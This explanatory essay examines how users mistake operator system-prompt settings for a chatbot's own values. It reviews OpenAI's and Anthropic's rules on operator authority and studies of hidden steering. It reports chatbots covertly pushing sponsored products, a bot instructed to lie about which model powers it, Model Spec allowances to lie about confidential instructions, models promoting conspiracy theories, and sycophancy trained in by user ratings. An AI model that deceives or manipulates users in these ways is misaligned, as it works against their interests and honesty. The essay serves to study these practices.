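# How users mistake operator-configured chatbot behavior for the model's own values

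## Who decides what a deployed chatbot says

When a bank, an airline or a shop puts a chatbot on its website, the chatbot usually runs on a language model that another company built. A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce more text. The organization that trains the model and sets the rules for its use is the *model developer*. The organization that builds a product on the model is the *operator*, and the person who talks to the finished product is the *user*. An operator configures its product largely by writing a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions in ordinary language that the model receives before the user's messages and that the user normally cannot see. The *deployed system* is the model plus everything around it that shapes the answers.

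Companies use different words for these parties. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls itself, the operators who build on its models, and end users "principals". OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, calls the operator the "developer", and laws often say "deployer". The division of labor is much the same whichever terms are used. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI sets boundaries and trains models to respect them, operators direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work within the remaining limits.

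Users see little besides the chatbot's answers, so they can easily misjudge which part of the system caused a behavior, an error called *misattribution*.

Suppose a pharmacy chain licenses a model and offers an assistant on its website. In the system prompt, the chain instructs the assistant to recommend the store brand and not to discuss competitors' prices. A user asks for the cheapest allergy tablet, and the assistant names the store brand. The next day the user finds a tablet with the same active ingredient for less at a supermarket and concludes that "this AI" is dishonest. The user has noticed something real, since somebody did decide to keep the cheaper tablet out of the answer. Whether "this AI" made that decision depends on which part of the deployed system the answer came from.

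### The layers

There are six places to look, roughly in the order in which they act on an answer.

| Layer | Who controls it | How fast it can change | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Model developer | Weeks to months | At most a version name |
| Model developer's system messages | Model developer | Minutes | Usually nothing |
| Operator's system prompt | Operator | Minutes | Usually nothing |
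| User's message | User | Every turn | All of it |
| Retrieved documents and tools | Operator picks the sources, outsiders may write them | Whenever a source changes | Sometimes a link |
| Output filters | Operator, model developer or both | With a software update | At most a blocked or altered answer |

Training is the slowest. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's usual procedure. OpenAI takes a model that has already learned from a large body of text and trains it further on examples of ideal responses. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and each round of training makes high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. OpenAI put GPT-4o into ChatGPT in May 2024 and over the following year released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness, each of which needed new training.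 The pharmacy chain can choose among the available models, but it doesn't take part in training them.

Developers publish documents about the behavior they are training for, and these partly describe targets rather than the model's actual behavior. OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its production models do not fully match its published specification, because training can lag behind the text, accidentally teach something inconsistent with it, or miss unusual situations.

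The model developer can also add its own messages when the model is used. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) reserves the "system" role for messages that OpenAI inserts, which outrank the operator's instructions. OpenAI acknowledges that operators may not know these messages exist. The programmer Simon Willison describes one in *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt* (2025). He asked GPT-5 for the current date through OpenAI's programming interface, which operators use, and got the right answer although he had supplied no date. When he added a system prompt telling the model to speak French, it gave the date in French, so his prompt had not replaced the hidden one. Another user extracted what looks like the hidden prompt's text, which also set a default answer length of 3 on a scale of 10, but Willison could not confirm the wording.

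An operator's post on OpenAI's forum, *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, describes a conflict between the operator's instructions and text that OpenAI adds to the prompt. The operator instructed four models to behave as though the date were February 6, 2026. GPT-5.2 did so, but GPT-5 mini answered February 12. This was one informal trial, and a date is harmless, but text that neither the operator nor the user wrote can reach the model with every question.

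The pharmacy's instruction is in the operator's system prompt. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) point out in *Who Controls the Conversation?* that changing this prompt takes a text edit and no retraining. Their examples come from companies that write prompts for their own chatbots. xAI revised Grok's prompt several times within one week of July 2025, and within months Anthropic's prompt for Claude went from allowing some sexual or violent creative writing to ruling out graphic versions. Most companies keep their prompts confidential and instruct the model to do the same. Anthropic is a partial exception. It publishes the core prompt for its own Claude apps on its *System prompts* page, but for current models it gives only the version used in some chats with web search turned off.

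The user's own message ranks below both sets of hidden instructions, but it can still change how the chatbot responds. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports tests on twelve models instructed to favor sponsored products. A user request of about thirty tokens (pieces of words) removed the effect in all twelve, except when the sponsored products were harmful. A pharmacy customer who asks for a comparison table might therefore get a more candid answer than one who asks for "the cheapest". The model may not receive everything the user wrote, however. According to OpenAI, the software cuts part of the history of a very long ChatGPT conversation before the model processes it, and the user may not know which part.

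Many assistants then look things up before they answer. The pharmacy's assistant might search the chain's product catalog, and if the catalog lists only what the chain sells, "cheapest" will mean cheapest in the catalog, even if no one wrote an instruction to hide anything. OpenAI gives retrieved text no authority by default, so its models are supposed to ignore a command planted in a web page, but the facts in that text still go into the answer.

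Filters come last. They are programs that check an answer before it reaches the screen and can block or alter it. Companies publish little about them, though OpenAI says its specification covers only the model and not the rest of the product, which includes other things that matter, such as memory, monitoring and policy enforcement. It adds that a model rarely has information about the safeguards outside it. With a filter, the pharmacy chain could let the model write a frank comparison and then remove every sentence that names a competitor. The customer would see the same unhelpful reply as before, even though the model had written a frank one.

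Like the customer, the companies behind a chatbot may not know all of its instructions. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) describes how each party appends its own instructions without seeing what the others have added, and concludes that in some supply chains nobody is well placed to know the complete set. The pharmacy chain knows its own prompt but may not know what the model developer placed above it.

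### A test for telling them apart

*Configured behavior* appears because of an operator's settings and goes away when the operator removes them. The *model's values* are the stable tendencies, produced by training, in what a model favors, refuses and says across many different system prompts, or with none. The term describes this pattern and implies nothing about inner experience. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the behavior would persist if the operator's instruction were removed and the model stayed the same.

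Since a model can answer the same question differently on different occasions, the test has to compare rates. Write *r*(*m*, *s*) for the share of answers in which model *m*, given instruction *s*, shows the behavior, and *r*(*m*, 0) for the share once the instruction is gone. The effect of the instruction on that model is then

*r*(*m*, *s*) − *r*(*m*, 0).

Suppose the pharmacy chain asks its assistant for the cheapest allergy tablet a hundred times with the instruction in place and a hundred times without it. If 95 answers name the store brand with the instruction and 10 do without it, the instruction accounts for the difference of 85 percentage points. If 90 answers still name the store brand without the instruction, the cause lies elsewhere, possibly in the catalog or the filters. The chain would have to remove those too before attributing the answers to the model's values. It would also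 have to use the same version of the model throughout, or the comparison would mix a configuration change with a training change.

Operators may not control all of the configuration. If Willison is right about the hidden message, an operator that sends GPT-5 an empty system prompt can still only measure the model together with whatever its developer adds at the time.

In the pharmacy case, the chatbot's answer can at least be compared with what OpenAI has published about how its models should behave. OpenAI forbids its models to pursue revenue for the company as a goal in itself. In one of its examples, a user on the free plan who is short of money asks about upgrading, and the approved answer says that the free plan may serve them well. A model that had learned to answer this way, and had no instruction about store brands, should name the cheaper tablet, but the test is needed to find out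 whether a particular model would.

### One behavior, two causes

The test is complicated by the fact that the instruction in the pharmacy's system prompt changes the answer only because the developer trained the model to follow it. OpenAI trains its models on a *chain of command*, an order of authority for conflicting instructions in which the operator ranks below OpenAI and above the user. OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values in October 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, but Mowshowitz (2026) compared the editions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged.

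One example in the 2025 edition closely resembles the pharmacy case. A store instructs its assistant not to mention other stores and to steer customers toward its own products. When a customer asks for a competitor's product, the assistant in the answer OpenAI marks as correct declines and offers to describe the store's similar products. The steering is configured behavior, since it would stop without the instruction, but the assistant was also trained to follow such instructions.

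If compliance is a trained tendency, it should differ from model to model. The best evidence that it does comes from *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tested 23 models as flight-booking assistants. The system prompt suggested, but did not require, favoring airlines that paid the booking company a commission. The assistant had to recommend either a cheap flight or a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much. The study ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended the sponsored flight 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%. Of the 23 models, 18 recommended it more than half the time.

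This is the counterfactual test with the instruction held fixed and the model changed instead. In the notation above, *r*(*m*, *s*) ranges from 28% to 83% across those four models for the same *s*. An operator that wrote this prompt would get a moderately pushy travel agent or a very pushy one, depending on whose model it had licensed.

Wu and colleagues take the rates to show each model's "default stance" between customer and company. They argue that a model that recommends the cheap flight has not failed to follow instructions, since the prompt only made a suggestion. Two rewordings of the prompt produced no statistically significant change, which supports their interpretation. But when they told the models outright to serve only the customer, GPT-5.1 recommended the sponsored flight *more* often in most conditions. That result is hard to reconcile with a settled preference, and some of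 the spread between models may come from how each one reacts to particular wording. The pharmacy's instruction is also firmer than a suggestion, and the differences between models might shrink under a direct order. Even so, the experiment rules out the idea that a chatbot's recommendations depend only on the prompt and not on the model.

There is no single correct figure for how much of the store-brand answer comes from the pharmacy chain and how much from the model. The behavior stops if the instruction is removed, but it may also stop, or become rarer, if a less compliant model is used. It still counts as "configured behavior" because the test is whether it stops without the instruction. The angry customer is partly right about the model, though. The model has a stable tendency to go along with an operator who wants prices left out, and by the definition above, that tendency is one of its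 values. But the customer has no grounds to believe that the model prefers the store brand, or that it would hide the cheaper tablet in another company's product.

### Misattribution in both directions

The customer has attributed configured behavior to the model. Neumann, Pi and Singh suggest that users may make this mistake, seeing behavior that a particular prompt produced as part of the model's inherent character. They do not measure this, and they note a general lack of evidence on how system prompts shape what users perceive.

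Users can also make the opposite mistake and attribute trained behavior to the operator. Suppose another customer asks the pharmacy's assistant about combining two medicines and gets an evasive answer full of warnings. The caution comes from the model's training, and the chain wrote nothing on the subject, but the customer assumes the chain's lawyers required it. A customer might also credit the chain for a patient, friendly manner that the model would have in any shop.

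Blaming the model for the pharmacy chain's instructions lets the chain avoid responsibility and may put the customer off an unrelated product that runs on the same model. A customer who instead blames the chain for the model's own behavior is holding it responsible for something it did not choose and perhaps cannot change. The first mistake also weakens an argument OpenAI gives for allowing operators broad latitude, that operators who impose overly restrictive rules will be less competitive in an open market. Competition hurts the pharmacy chain only if its customers hold it responsible, and a customer who decides that AI is dishonest may keep buying medicine there.

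Sometimes the model developer and the operator are the same company, as with ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude apps. A user who blames OpenAI for something ChatGPT said then has the right company, whether the cause was the model's training or the system prompt. It can still be hard to tell which was responsible, even for people inside the company. In late April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT excessively flattering and agreeable. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that the system message used at launch had unintended effects and that the company had found a fix. Willison, in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (2025), compared leaked copies of the old and new prompts and attributed the behavior to the old one, which told the model to adapt to the user's tone. Three days later, OpenAI published an early assessment that attributed the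 behavior mainly to training changes that together had weakened the signal keeping flattery in check. These changes included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

To fix the problem, OpenAI first edited the system prompt late on a Sunday night, which it said quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the earlier model, which took about 24 hours. The new instruction had reduced a tendency that came at least partly from training. So if a behavior fades after a prompt edit, the old prompt did not necessarily cause it. To test whether it did, an operator has to remove the old instruction without replacing it.

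How far a problem can spread also depends on the layer where it occurs. Anthropic notes that its updates to the system prompt for its own apps do not apply to the interface that operators build on, so a fault in that prompt would stay in Anthropic's apps. But a fault in the trained model could also appear in the pharmacy's assistant and every other product that runs on the same version.

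## What model developers let operators change and conceal

The pharmacy chain can write anything in its system prompt, but the model developer decides how much authority the prompt has. OpenAI has published its rules on this in the Model Spec since May 2024. The October 27, 2025 edition divides the chain of command into five levels of authority (OpenAI, 2025).

### The pharmacy's instruction, level by level

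The highest level, *root*, contains rules that no message can override, including messages from OpenAI. They come only from the Model Spec and mostly forbid things, such as contributing to catastrophic risks or breaking the law. Recommending a store brand violates none of them. The rule against pursuing revenue is also a root rule. OpenAI's example is revenue for itself "or other large language model providers", but the pharmacy chain isn't a model provider. The model may try to sell the chain's tablets because the chain's instruction gives it that goal.

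OpenAI can vary its *system*-level rules by product or by characteristics of the user, such as age. An operator's system prompt, despite its name, belongs one level down, as a "developer message". Under one system-level rule, if local law requires the model to leave out information that OpenAI's own rules would allow, the model must tell the user in each response what kind of information is missing and why. A customer in a country that banned price comparisons would therefore learn that something was missing, but the customer has much weaker protection when the pharmacy chain orders the same omission.

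The chain's instruction is at the *developer* level, and the model should obey it unless it conflicts with a root or system rule. OpenAI also puts some of its own defaults at this level, and an operator can explicitly switch them off. Under one of these defaults, the model answers medical, legal and financial questions with information and a short disclaimer, and leaves definitive advice to licensed professionals. This complicates the case of the customer who blamed the chain's lawyers for a cautious answer about combining two medicines, because OpenAI wrote the default but the chain left it on.

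The customer's request for the cheapest tablet has *user*-level authority, so the chain's instruction overrides it. OpenAI's rules against lying and in favor of objectivity are defaults at the same level, so either the user or the operator can override them with an explicit instruction.

*Guidelines* are weaker still, since context alone can override them. A user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly permitted swearing. Expressing uncertainty is also a guideline, so a pharmacy that prompts the model to give brisk, confident answers could remove a hedge without mentioning uncertainty.

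The model is supposed to collect all the instructions that might apply. It then discards any that conflict with the wording or intent of a higher-level instruction, are replaced by a later message at the same level, or look like mistakes. None of these reasons applies to the pharmacy's instruction, so the assistant recommends the store brand.

### Steering, secrecy and lies

OpenAI prohibits the model from steering the user "in pursuit of an agenda of its own", and counts concealing relevant facts and selectively omitting viewpoints as steering. The pharmacy's assistant conceals a relevant fact, but it serves the chain's agenda rather than its own, so the rule doesn't assure the customer that they aren't being steered.

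In one of OpenAI's examples, an operator tells the model to answer from the point of view of someone who opposes affirmative action. A user asks, "Do you believe in affirmative action?" OpenAI's approved answer begins with "No" and goes on to call the policy contradictory. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know the operator has changed the default, but says it generally gives operators broad latitude to do so. A user who asks what "you" believe and gets a direct reply in the first person is likely to mistake it for the model's own view.

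The customer does somewhat better by asking a direct question. Suppose an operator has told the model to use only metric units, and a user asks how many miles away the sun is. OpenAI wants the model to say that it can't answer in miles and then give the distance in kilometers. It treats silently switching to kilometers as a violation because that misleads the user. By the same reasoning, if a pharmacy customer asks what other shops charge, the assistant should say that it can't compare prices. But OpenAI makes an exception for instructions the operator has explicitly marked as confidential, so the pharmacy chain can remove this protection by adding a sentence to its prompt.

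Even without such a marking, the model keeps the system prompt private by default. OpenAI compares the model to a customer-service agent who has studied a training manual but should not show it to customers or reveal that it exists. The model can usually share some facts about itself, such as its model family and the tools it can use. In another example, a shop forbids its assistant to give refunds and tells it to use empathetic language when it turns customers down. The shop lets the assistant reveal the ban on refunds but not the instruction about empathy. A customer who concludes that the assistant was kind and only the shop's policy was harsh has credited the model with empathetic language that the shop ordered.

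OpenAI also ranks the ways a model can respond when it has a secret to protect. A good answer is best, followed by a refusal, a lie of omission, a lie of commission and, last, revealing the secret. In OpenAI's example, the model has a strictly confidential instruction never to use the word "delve". The model should decline to answer if a user asks whether its instructions contain the word. If the user then tries to reconstruct the text piece by piece, a refusal could confirm a guess, so OpenAI allows the model to answer "NO" when the truth is yes. OpenAI restricts such lies to secrets that someone has explicitly marked as confidential, and expects them to be extremely rare in normal use.

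An operator can also tell a model to lie about something a customer might ordinarily ask. OpenAI's example is a bot called Fred, built on GPT-4, whose operator wants to hide that fact and tells Fred to say it doesn't know or to deflect. When a user asks whether GPT-4 powers it, OpenAI approves the reply "I'm not sure, I'm just a bot named Fred." OpenAI wants the model to comply "without trying to police the truth", but warns that using a model to mislead people may violate its usage policies. It may later act against the operator's account.

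The same rule on lying applies to letting a user think the assistant is human. OpenAI permits a natural reply to "how are you?" if it is neither intended nor likely to mislead the user about this. On a literal reading, though, an operator could override the rule with an explicit instruction, as it can with other user-level defaults. Any prohibition would then have to come from usage policies and, in some places, the law.

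### A promise for OpenAI's own products

OpenAI holds itself to a higher standard than it sets for operators. For ChatGPT and its other consumer products, it commits to being open about the important rules behind its models' behavior and about significant changes it makes to that behavior, for example through system messages. It also promises that customization in these products will never override any principle above the guideline level unless the law requires it. OpenAI encourages operators to follow the same principles but does not require it, because doing so "may not make sense in all cases".

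Whether an instruction is allowed can therefore depend on where the pharmacy chain puts it. Read strictly, OpenAI's promise would stop a company's "custom GPT", an extension that runs inside ChatGPT, from overriding the rules on lying and objectivity, but the assistant on the pharmacy's own website could override both. Users also can't rely on the ChatGPT name to tell whether the promise applies. OpenAI exempts the administrators of workplace subscriptions, so an employee may use ChatGPT through an employer that has made no such promise.

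This difference appears to remain after the reorganization of October 29, 2026. The commitments and the exemption both belong to what OpenAI calls its red-line principles, which Mowshowitz found unchanged when he compared the two editions. In announcing the new edition, OpenAI emphasized that models need to understand human intentions in situations their instructions don't address. The main additions concern that kind of judgment, and they do little to limit an operator who states clearly what it wants.

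Users and operators can still explicitly ask for a particular perspective, Newsroom America reports, but the model should not adopt one merely because someone would probably like to hear it. A new part of OpenAI's Model Spec covers memories, past conversations and other context. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), preferences that the model infers from context may never override explicit instructions at the same or a higher level. If a pharmacy's assistant remembered from earlier chats that a customer always wanted the lowest price, the operator's instruction to promote the store brand would still take priority.

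The new edition also tells the model to consider how people would respond to consequences they have overlooked, without substituting its own judgment for theirs. OpenAI extends this approach to operator instructions in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes. The pharmacy's assistant might then interpret the ban on discussing competitors in light of what the chain would want on reflection. But the chain would presumably be content to sell a slightly overpriced tablet.

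Users do gain some transparency about memory. KIberblick reports that the model should answer fully and accurately when asked how it used context, and suggests that people test this by asking why an answer was personalized. Mowshowitz's finding that the editions are similar in practice suggests that the 2025 rule on confidential prompts remains in force. If so, the assistant should explain how it used the customer's own history but may refuse to explain how it used the chain's instructions.

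### Limits that operators cannot remove

Anthropic gives operators much of the same freedom but guarantees users more protections that operators can't remove. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and behavior Anthropic wants from its models, asks Claude to treat an operator much like a reasonably trusted manager. Claude should follow an unexplained instruction if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for it. The pharmacy's instruction easily passes that test, since few shops promote their competitors.

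Operators can give Claude a different name and personality, and can have it keep the system prompt confidential and decline to say which model a product uses. But Claude should not deny being Claude, and it should never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. Whatever the operator says, Claude should also tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so they can look elsewhere. An operator could build a version of Fred on Claude that declined to identify its model, but Fred's pretended ignorance would be hard to reconcile with these rules. And if a pharmacy customer asked about other shops' prices, the assistant should at least say that it can't discuss them.

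Anthropic's usage policy also requires operators to tell users of consumer-facing chatbots that they are dealing with an AI. Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI is narrower. It forbids people to pass off generated content as solely human work in order to deceive. That rule would not help a customer who knows that the pharmacy's assistant is a machine and wants to know whose interests it serves.

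Anthropic's additional protections might not change the answer about allergy tablets. If the customer asks only for the cheapest tablet and the assistant replies that the store brand is the cheapest it can offer, the reply is not plainly false, but the customer doesn't learn that there is anything more to ask about. Anthropic says that operators may restrict Claude's helpfulness but may not turn Claude against users' basic interests. Whether a few dollars on a packet of tablets crosses that line is a matter of judgment. Claude 4.5 Opus still recommended the sponsored flight in some of Wu and colleagues' trials, so the protections leave room for some commercial steering.

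### Can public rules make a hidden prompt honest?

OpenAI says that it provides transparency "primarily through this Model Spec", which suggests a defense of hidden prompts. If the developer publishes what operators may change and conceal, anyone can learn that a chatbot may have secret instructions and what they may contain. On this view, the pharmacy deceives nobody by keeping its own prompt private. Operators may also keep a prompt secret because it contains business information, and OpenAI notes that some detailed safety policies would reveal dangerous information if the model recited them.

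This defense is strongest for refusals. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced an earlier edition, OpenAI said it meant the section on limits to cover every reason for its models to refuse a request. A request for a competitor's price is not one of those reasons, so a customer who knew the list could infer, without seeing the prompt, that the pharmacy chain was behind the refusal. Publishing general rules would then help people tell whether a behavior came from the developer or the operator.

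The customer would need to know the list, though, and OpenAI says that users may be unaware that operators' messages exist. Wider publicity could partly solve this, but the customer would also have to know *whose* list to consult, which is a larger problem. OpenAI and Anthropic have different rules, and OpenAI lets operators conceal that a product runs on its model, so someone talking to Fred cannot look up the rules that apply to Fred. The operator might even be running an openly available model on its own computers, outside any developer's supervision. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* rejects the idea that capable open models make OpenAI's document irrelevant. That seems right for people who know they are using an OpenAI product, but the document doesn't help people who can't find out whether they are.

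Most people benefit from food safety regulations without reading them, because inspectors and journalists read them. Customers could benefit from the Model Spec in the same way, but only if someone can check whether a particular product follows it. Food inspectors are allowed into the kitchen, whereas an outsider who has read the Model Spec still has no access to the pharmacy's prompt.

The defense also fails to the extent that models don't behave as their developers intend. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests that measure the gap between OpenAI's document and its models' behavior. That gap particularly affects the inference about refusals. If a flaw in training makes a model refuse a harmless question, knowing the list will lead a customer to blame the pharmacy chain confidently and wrongly.

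Even if followed perfectly, the rules may not rule out much. Under the 2025 edition, an operator can give the assistant a political slant, have it promote the operator's products and hide which model it uses. A customer who read these rules would learn only that the pharmacy's recommendation might be candid or a sales pitch, which a cautious person would already suspect. Mowshowitz makes a related complaint that many of the 2026 edition's new examples have obvious answers and don't show readers what OpenAI wants in difficult cases.

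A rule that no operator can remove is more informative because it applies to every product that runs on the model. If Claude always discloses what it can't help with, a customer who knows that the assistant runs on Claude and sees no such notice has some evidence that the chain has not put the question off limits. OpenAI's similar rule doesn't support that conclusion, because the chain may have marked its instruction as confidential. The argument from public rules is therefore reasonable for a few fixed guarantees but weak as a general defense of whatever an operator chooses to hide.

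### Whether competition fills the gap

Besides relying on publication, OpenAI expects competition to discourage operators from being too restrictive. This is plausible for restrictions that users can see. If a recipe app's assistant annoys people by refusing too many reasonable questions, they can switch to another app without knowing which layer caused the refusals.

Steering is different because the customer may never notice it. The pharmacy's assistant answers promptly and politely, and the customer leaves with tablets that work. The chain earns more on each sale, so the instruction may give it an advantage over competitors. A booking company that collected commissions on sponsored flights, like the one in Wu and colleagues' experiment, would likewise have more money to spend on attracting customers. Many people also choose a pharmacy because it is nearby, and a mildly biased chatbot is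 unlikely to make them switch to one farther away.

OpenAI points out that users can always get a transparent experience by going to its own products, so a customer can put the same question to ChatGPT and compare the answers. This would work reasonably well for a question about combining two medicines, but less well for prices. The pharmacy's assistant may be searching only the chain's catalog, and a difference between the answers would not show whether the catalog or an instruction caused it. Asking for a comparison table, as in *Just Ask for a Table*, is even easier. Both remedies depend on the customer suspecting that the first answer left something out.

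## How far hidden instructions change answers, and whether users notice

When the pharmacy chain instructs the assistant to favor its store brand, the assistant's answers may change. The customer may notice the slant, and may also correctly attribute it to the pharmacy chain. Researchers have often measured whether answers change and sometimes whether users notice, but they have hardly ever asked users whom they hold responsible.

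Many of the experiments also measure persuasion, meaning whether people picked the product or changed their minds. This is separate from whether they noticed the influence, since a customer can recognize a sales pitch and still buy the product.

### Telling the model who is asking

In *Position is Power*, Neumann and colleagues tested what happens when a hidden system prompt describes the user to the model. They used a large and a cheaper model each from OpenAI (GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini), Anthropic (Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku) and Google (Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B). They assigned the user to one of 50 groups, such as socialists, Christians, union leaders or people with a physical disability, and asked the model to write 200 words about each of the 50 groups. They stated the user's identity in the system prompt in one version and in the user's own message in another.

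A sentiment classifier, a program that rates the emotional tone of a text, scored how negative each description was. Write *s*(*i*, *j*) for the negativity of the description of group *j* when the user belongs to group *i*. The spread for group *j* is then

*B*(*j*) = max *s*(*i*, *j*) − min *s*(*i*, *j*),

where the maximum and minimum run over all the audiences *i*. If a model describes centrists in the same tone to everyone, the spread for centrists is zero. The researchers averaged the spread over all the described groups, once for system prompts and once for user messages, and subtracted the second average from the first. The difference was 0.335 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.227 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 0.197 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 0.127 for GPT-4o. It was only 0.062 for the small Gemini model and practically zero (−0.003) for GPT-4o mini. When the prompts merely hinted at the identity, by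 listing things the person likes and does, the difference for Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell to 0.166.

When the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that centrists pose as moderates while preserving a system that exploits workers. When it identified the user as a nationalist, Claude wrote that centrists lack the courage to stand up for the nation. When users gave their identity in their own messages instead, Claude gave both much the same neutral description of centrists as people who borrow ideas from left and right. A socialist who read the first answer might well conclude that Claude leans left, and a nationalist who read the second might conclude that it leans right.

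The researchers also gave the models 40 scenarios about scarce resources, each with four cases to rank, and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, a measure of how closely two rankings agree. In five of the six models, stating the user's identity in the system prompt moved the rankings further from the model's usual order than stating it in the user's message. In a scenario about organ transplants, Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked the patients A, B, C, D when the user's message identified the user as Black. When the system prompt did so, it ranked them A, C, B, D and explained its choice in an imitation of Black American slang. When the identity was only hinted at, though, hints in the user's message moved the larger models' rankings more than hints in the system prompt.

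The two versions differ in wording as well as position. The user's message contained only "I am" and the identity, while the system prompt also told the model to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity". That extra instruction could account for some of the gap, perhaps most of it, which weakens the experiment as evidence about where information sits in a prompt. It's still good evidence that two hidden sentences can change what a person reads about other people. No users took part, so the experiment measured only whether the answer changed.

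### Advertisements inside answers

Advertising makes it easier to study whether users notice hidden instructions, because the researchers know which products they planted. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that looked like ChatGPT and prompted it to work products into its replies. They told 179 participants that the study was about the chatbot's personality. Participants got either no ads, unlabeled ads, or ads with a small "Sponsored" link below the answer. About half of each group used a version running on GPT-4o, and the rest used one running on the older GPT-3.5.

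Depending on the group, between 67% and 88% of the people who received ads noticed products or brands in the answers. Fewer recognized them as advertising. One participant writing a story noticed that the chatbot had brought in Marvel, but thought the mention was simply relevant. About half of those shown the "Sponsored" link said they hadn't noticed it, and hardly anyone clicked it.

Participants rated GPT-4o with unlabeled ads as more credible, helpful and convincing than GPT-4o without ads, perhaps partly because some took the product links for references. The version with labeled ads scored lower than the unlabeled one. Each group had only about 30 people, so small differences in ratings may not replicate, but there is little sign that hidden advertising lowers users' opinion of a chatbot. The chatbot also advertised more heavily than a cautious company probably would, with nearly eight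 placements in an average conversation. Lighter advertising might be harder to spot.

A larger experiment measured what people chose as well as what they noticed. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick a book from a catalog of 5,495. The software randomly selected a fifth of the books to be sponsored, so they were no better on average than the others. Participants used either an ordinary search engine or a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

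| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade, plus a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

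A participant's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scores zero. By chance, people would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Moving from a search engine to a chatbot made little difference by itself, and the instruction to persuade accounted for most of the increase.

Only 22.3% of the people who used the persuasive chatbot noticed any bias. When the prompt also told the model to hide its intent, the figure was 14.6%. Those who did notice could usually tell which books the chatbot was pushing: without the instruction to hide intent, 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored.

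The way the models steered people helps explain why so few noticed. The models praised the sponsored books lavishly, but the conversations that ended in a sponsored choice differed from the rest more in how the models treated the other books, which they described briefly and flatly or with caveats. This is a correlation, since the models chose their own tactics in each conversation, but an effect is plausible because a reader who has seen only one description of a book can't tell that it is unusually dull.

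Participants who used a chatbot were more satisfied with the experience than those who used search. Salvi and colleagues afterward let everyone trade their book for a dollar, and people who had faced a persuasive chatbot kept their books about as often as anyone else. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the trade again. The share who kept their books fell by about five percentage points in the three persuasion groups, so most people who had kept their book the first time kept it again.

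Under each set of instructions, the rate at which people chose a sponsored book did not differ significantly among the five models. Wu and colleagues found large differences between models in their flight-booking experiment, possibly because their prompt only suggested favoring the sponsor, while the bookshop's prompt ordered it. The comparison is loose, because the flight-booking experiment counted the models' recommendations and the bookshop experiment counted people's choices.

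Users who suspect something can ask for a comparison table. In *Just Ask for a Table*, that request cut sponsored recommendations by ten openly available models from 46.9% to 1.0%. With GPT-4o, the request reduced sponsored recommendations to zero, while the most effective system prompt rewrite the experimenters tried reduced them from 45% to 26%. Asking the model to ignore its instructions was less reliable, and one model still recommended the sponsored product 13% of the time. But more than three quarters of the people who used the persuasive bookseller chatbot noticed no bias, so they would have had no particular reason to ask for a table.

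High user ratings don't show that hidden instructions are harmless. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model instructed to argue for or against it. People whose chatbot promoted the theory rated the chatbot as more informative and collaborative than people whose chatbot debunked it. They also reported more trust in AI, although the researchers had written the instruction and allowed the model to lie. Training still limited what the prompt could do, since GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote the theories.

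### A hidden strategy and its reveal

Shopping experiments last a few minutes, but in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) followed 22 people who chatted over several weeks with Day, a companion chatbot the researchers built on Claude Sonnet 4. Before each session, a second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read the earlier conversations and wrote a psychological profile of the person and a set of goals for the next chat. The system prompt also contained one of two strategies. Under the "vertical" strategy, Day kept digging into a topic even when the person tried to deflect. Under the "horizontal" strategy, it got "bored" and changed the subject. The researchers switched strategies on fixed dates, and 18 of the 22 participants experienced both.

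Participants knew they were talking to an AI, but not that it had a strategy. In interviews afterward, half of them said Day had sometimes seemed to have its own agenda. They had noticed the strategy's effects but described them as a trait of Day. One said it had "a mind of its own".

The interviewers then showed each participant the profile, the goals and the strategy. Yun and colleagues report that this changed how all 22 understood their conversations. One participant had believed that Day had learned not to pry, but found out that the horizontal version never pried. Several laughed at themselves for changing their own behavior in the hope of influencing Day.

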